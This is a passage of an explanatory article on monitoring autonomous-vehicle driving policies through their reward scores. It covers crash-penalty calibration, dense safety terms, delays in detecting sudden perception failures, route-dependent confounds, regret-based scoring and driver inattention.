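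The other two failed a stricter check, which calculates how often a car could crash before its score fell below that of a parked car. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, half a trip earns 50, a crash loses 60 and staying parked earns nothing. A crash halfway then scores −10, which is correctly worse than staying parked. But one successful trip offsets ten such crashes, so a car that crashes every 6 km on average scores the same as a parked one.

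By this measure, all nine rewards allow a crash rate at least 2,000 times as high as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. All were meant for training, where a heavy crash penalty can teach an inexperienced policy never to move. They would still make poor monitors, because a large increase in dangerous driving would barely lower the score.

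Raising the crash penalty to a realistic level creates a different problem, because testing the penalty term for a change would amount to counting deaths, which is slow. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing every term in money, and cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for a statistical life. At one death per 100 million miles, deaths cost an average of 12 cents per mile. If the death rate doubled, the average would rise by another 12 cents, but almost every mile would still have a cost of zero.

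A useful monitor therefore needs denser safety terms that respond to danger in ordinary driving. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) proposes a risk term based on formal models of safe distance, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Such a term can fall whenever the car leaves too small a margin, even if no crash follows.

Dense reward terms are often imperfect stand-ins for safety. At least 13 of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed used rewards for behaviour such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. Such terms would penalise a car for moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. This is dangerous in training because the software learns to exploit the reward. Monitoring a fixed policy avoids that problem, unless the carmaker starts choosing software updates by their reward scores.

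The reward can also leave out aspects of driving. It does not penalize harsh braking if it has no comfort term, or running red lights if it has no term for traffic rules. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that many driving rewards combine conflicting aims crudely and ignore the context. A carmaker could avoid some of these problems by monitoring progress, comfort and distance separately, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. Greenberg and Mannor's method can monitor several signals at once, but doing so requires more data. With 40 points per episode for each signal, the method must estimate 820 separate variances and covariances for one signal and 7,260 for three.

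The weighted test adds another problem because its weights depend on how steady a reward is, regardless of how dangerous a fall in it would be. In the commute example, it gives the quiet motorway 100 times the weight of the city. If most of the danger is at city junctions, the test gives the least weight to the most dangerous declines. A separate, unweighted test of the junctions would be a sensible addition.

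### Too slow for a sudden failure

A car can crash after its perception fails for less than a second. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway and made the lead vehicle disappear from the following car's perception for more than 0.4 s. The lead vehicle then reappeared, but the following car braked late and collided in 27.3% of runs. The minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 s in normal runs to 0.7 s.

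The reward test can raise an alarm during an episode, which Greenberg and Mannor say is necessary for critical failures. But if it ran 40 times in a half-hour drive, the tests would be 45 s apart, and a car at 33.4 m/s covers 1.5 km in that time. Testing every second would shorten the wait, but the reward would still have to fall far enough to stand out from its normal variation. In the simulated highway failure, the distance term might not fall at all until the lead vehicle reappeared.

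Reward monitoring is better suited to faults that last for days, such as a camera that slowly shifts out of alignment or an update that makes the car follow too closely. After a warning at ten trips, the car could go in for repair or the carmaker could withdraw the update. The car still needs faster monitors and automatic emergency braking for sudden failures.

### When the route changes

A driver's switch to harder routes can look like a decline in the car's performance. Suppose a healthy car averages 0.9 points per second on motorways and 0.5 in cities. If its owner changes jobs and the motorway share of driving time drops from 80% to 50%, the average falls from 0.82 to 0.70. The test would correctly detect a lower reward even though nothing was wrong with the car.

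The weighted test is especially vulnerable to this because it compares the same step across episodes. Every HalfCheetah run starts in much the same way, but ten minutes into a trip, one car may be on a motorway and another at a traffic light. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the right reward also varies with the task: lane keeping calls for smooth tracking, while merging and intersections need more emphasis on safety and interaction.

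Carmakers could treat each drive over a stretch of road as an episode and compare it only with other drives over that stretch in similar traffic and weather. In the HalfCheetah simulation, 300 reference episodes were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably. A commuter who passes a stretch twice each working day would take 30 weeks to supply that many, but a fleet could supply them in a day on a busy road. Data would still be hard to collect for rarely used roads and unusual weather.

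Another remedy is to compare each decision with the alternatives available at that moment. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) did this for simulated driving in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*. After each drive, they used what the other road users did to find the best action the car could have taken. Regret is the difference between the reward for that action and the reward for the action the car took. A difficult junction lowers both rewards, so it need not increase regret.

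Raw regret was still hard to compare between situations. In one scene, the car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would move off, changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at an intersection. The collision had a regret score of 11.4 and the swerve 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues then converted rewards into probabilities, which measure how reasonable each action was compared with the other options in the same scene. The collision now scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34, the order most people would expect. They used the method to select recordings for retraining and did not test it as an alarm, but a carmaker could track the same score across a fleet.

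### What the score leaves out about the driver

At Level 2, the reward depends on both the software and the driver, and only the software has a fixed policy. If a driver looks at a phone for ten seconds on a clear road, the reward doesn't fall, because the car drives just as well as before. It falls only if the car then needs help and the driver fails to give it. In the month-long Volvo and Tesla studies, drivers' attention slipped over a few weeks, but a reward based on speed, comfort and distance could have stayed level throughout.

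An attentive driver can also hide a decline in the automation's performance. If drivers brake early whenever the software misses a vehicle, the distance term may hardly change. Leaving manual driving out of the score hides more of the decline, because time to collision often reaches its lowest point just after the driver takes over. A carmaker should therefore keep scoring for several seconds after a takeover and include that period in the automation's score.

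Adding a penalty for looking away would make the score respond to inattention, but the penalty would depend on the driver-monitoring system, which rated the Philadelphia driver as attentive until impact. Combining attention and driving quality in one number would also make it unclear whether to alert a distracted driver or repair a fault such as a misaligned camera. Separate tests of the reward, the driver's gaze and the number of takeovers can run in parallel, and the bootstrap can limit their combined false alarm rate. Reference data for the driver would need regular checks, because a driver who has been inattentive since the first day will never show a decline.
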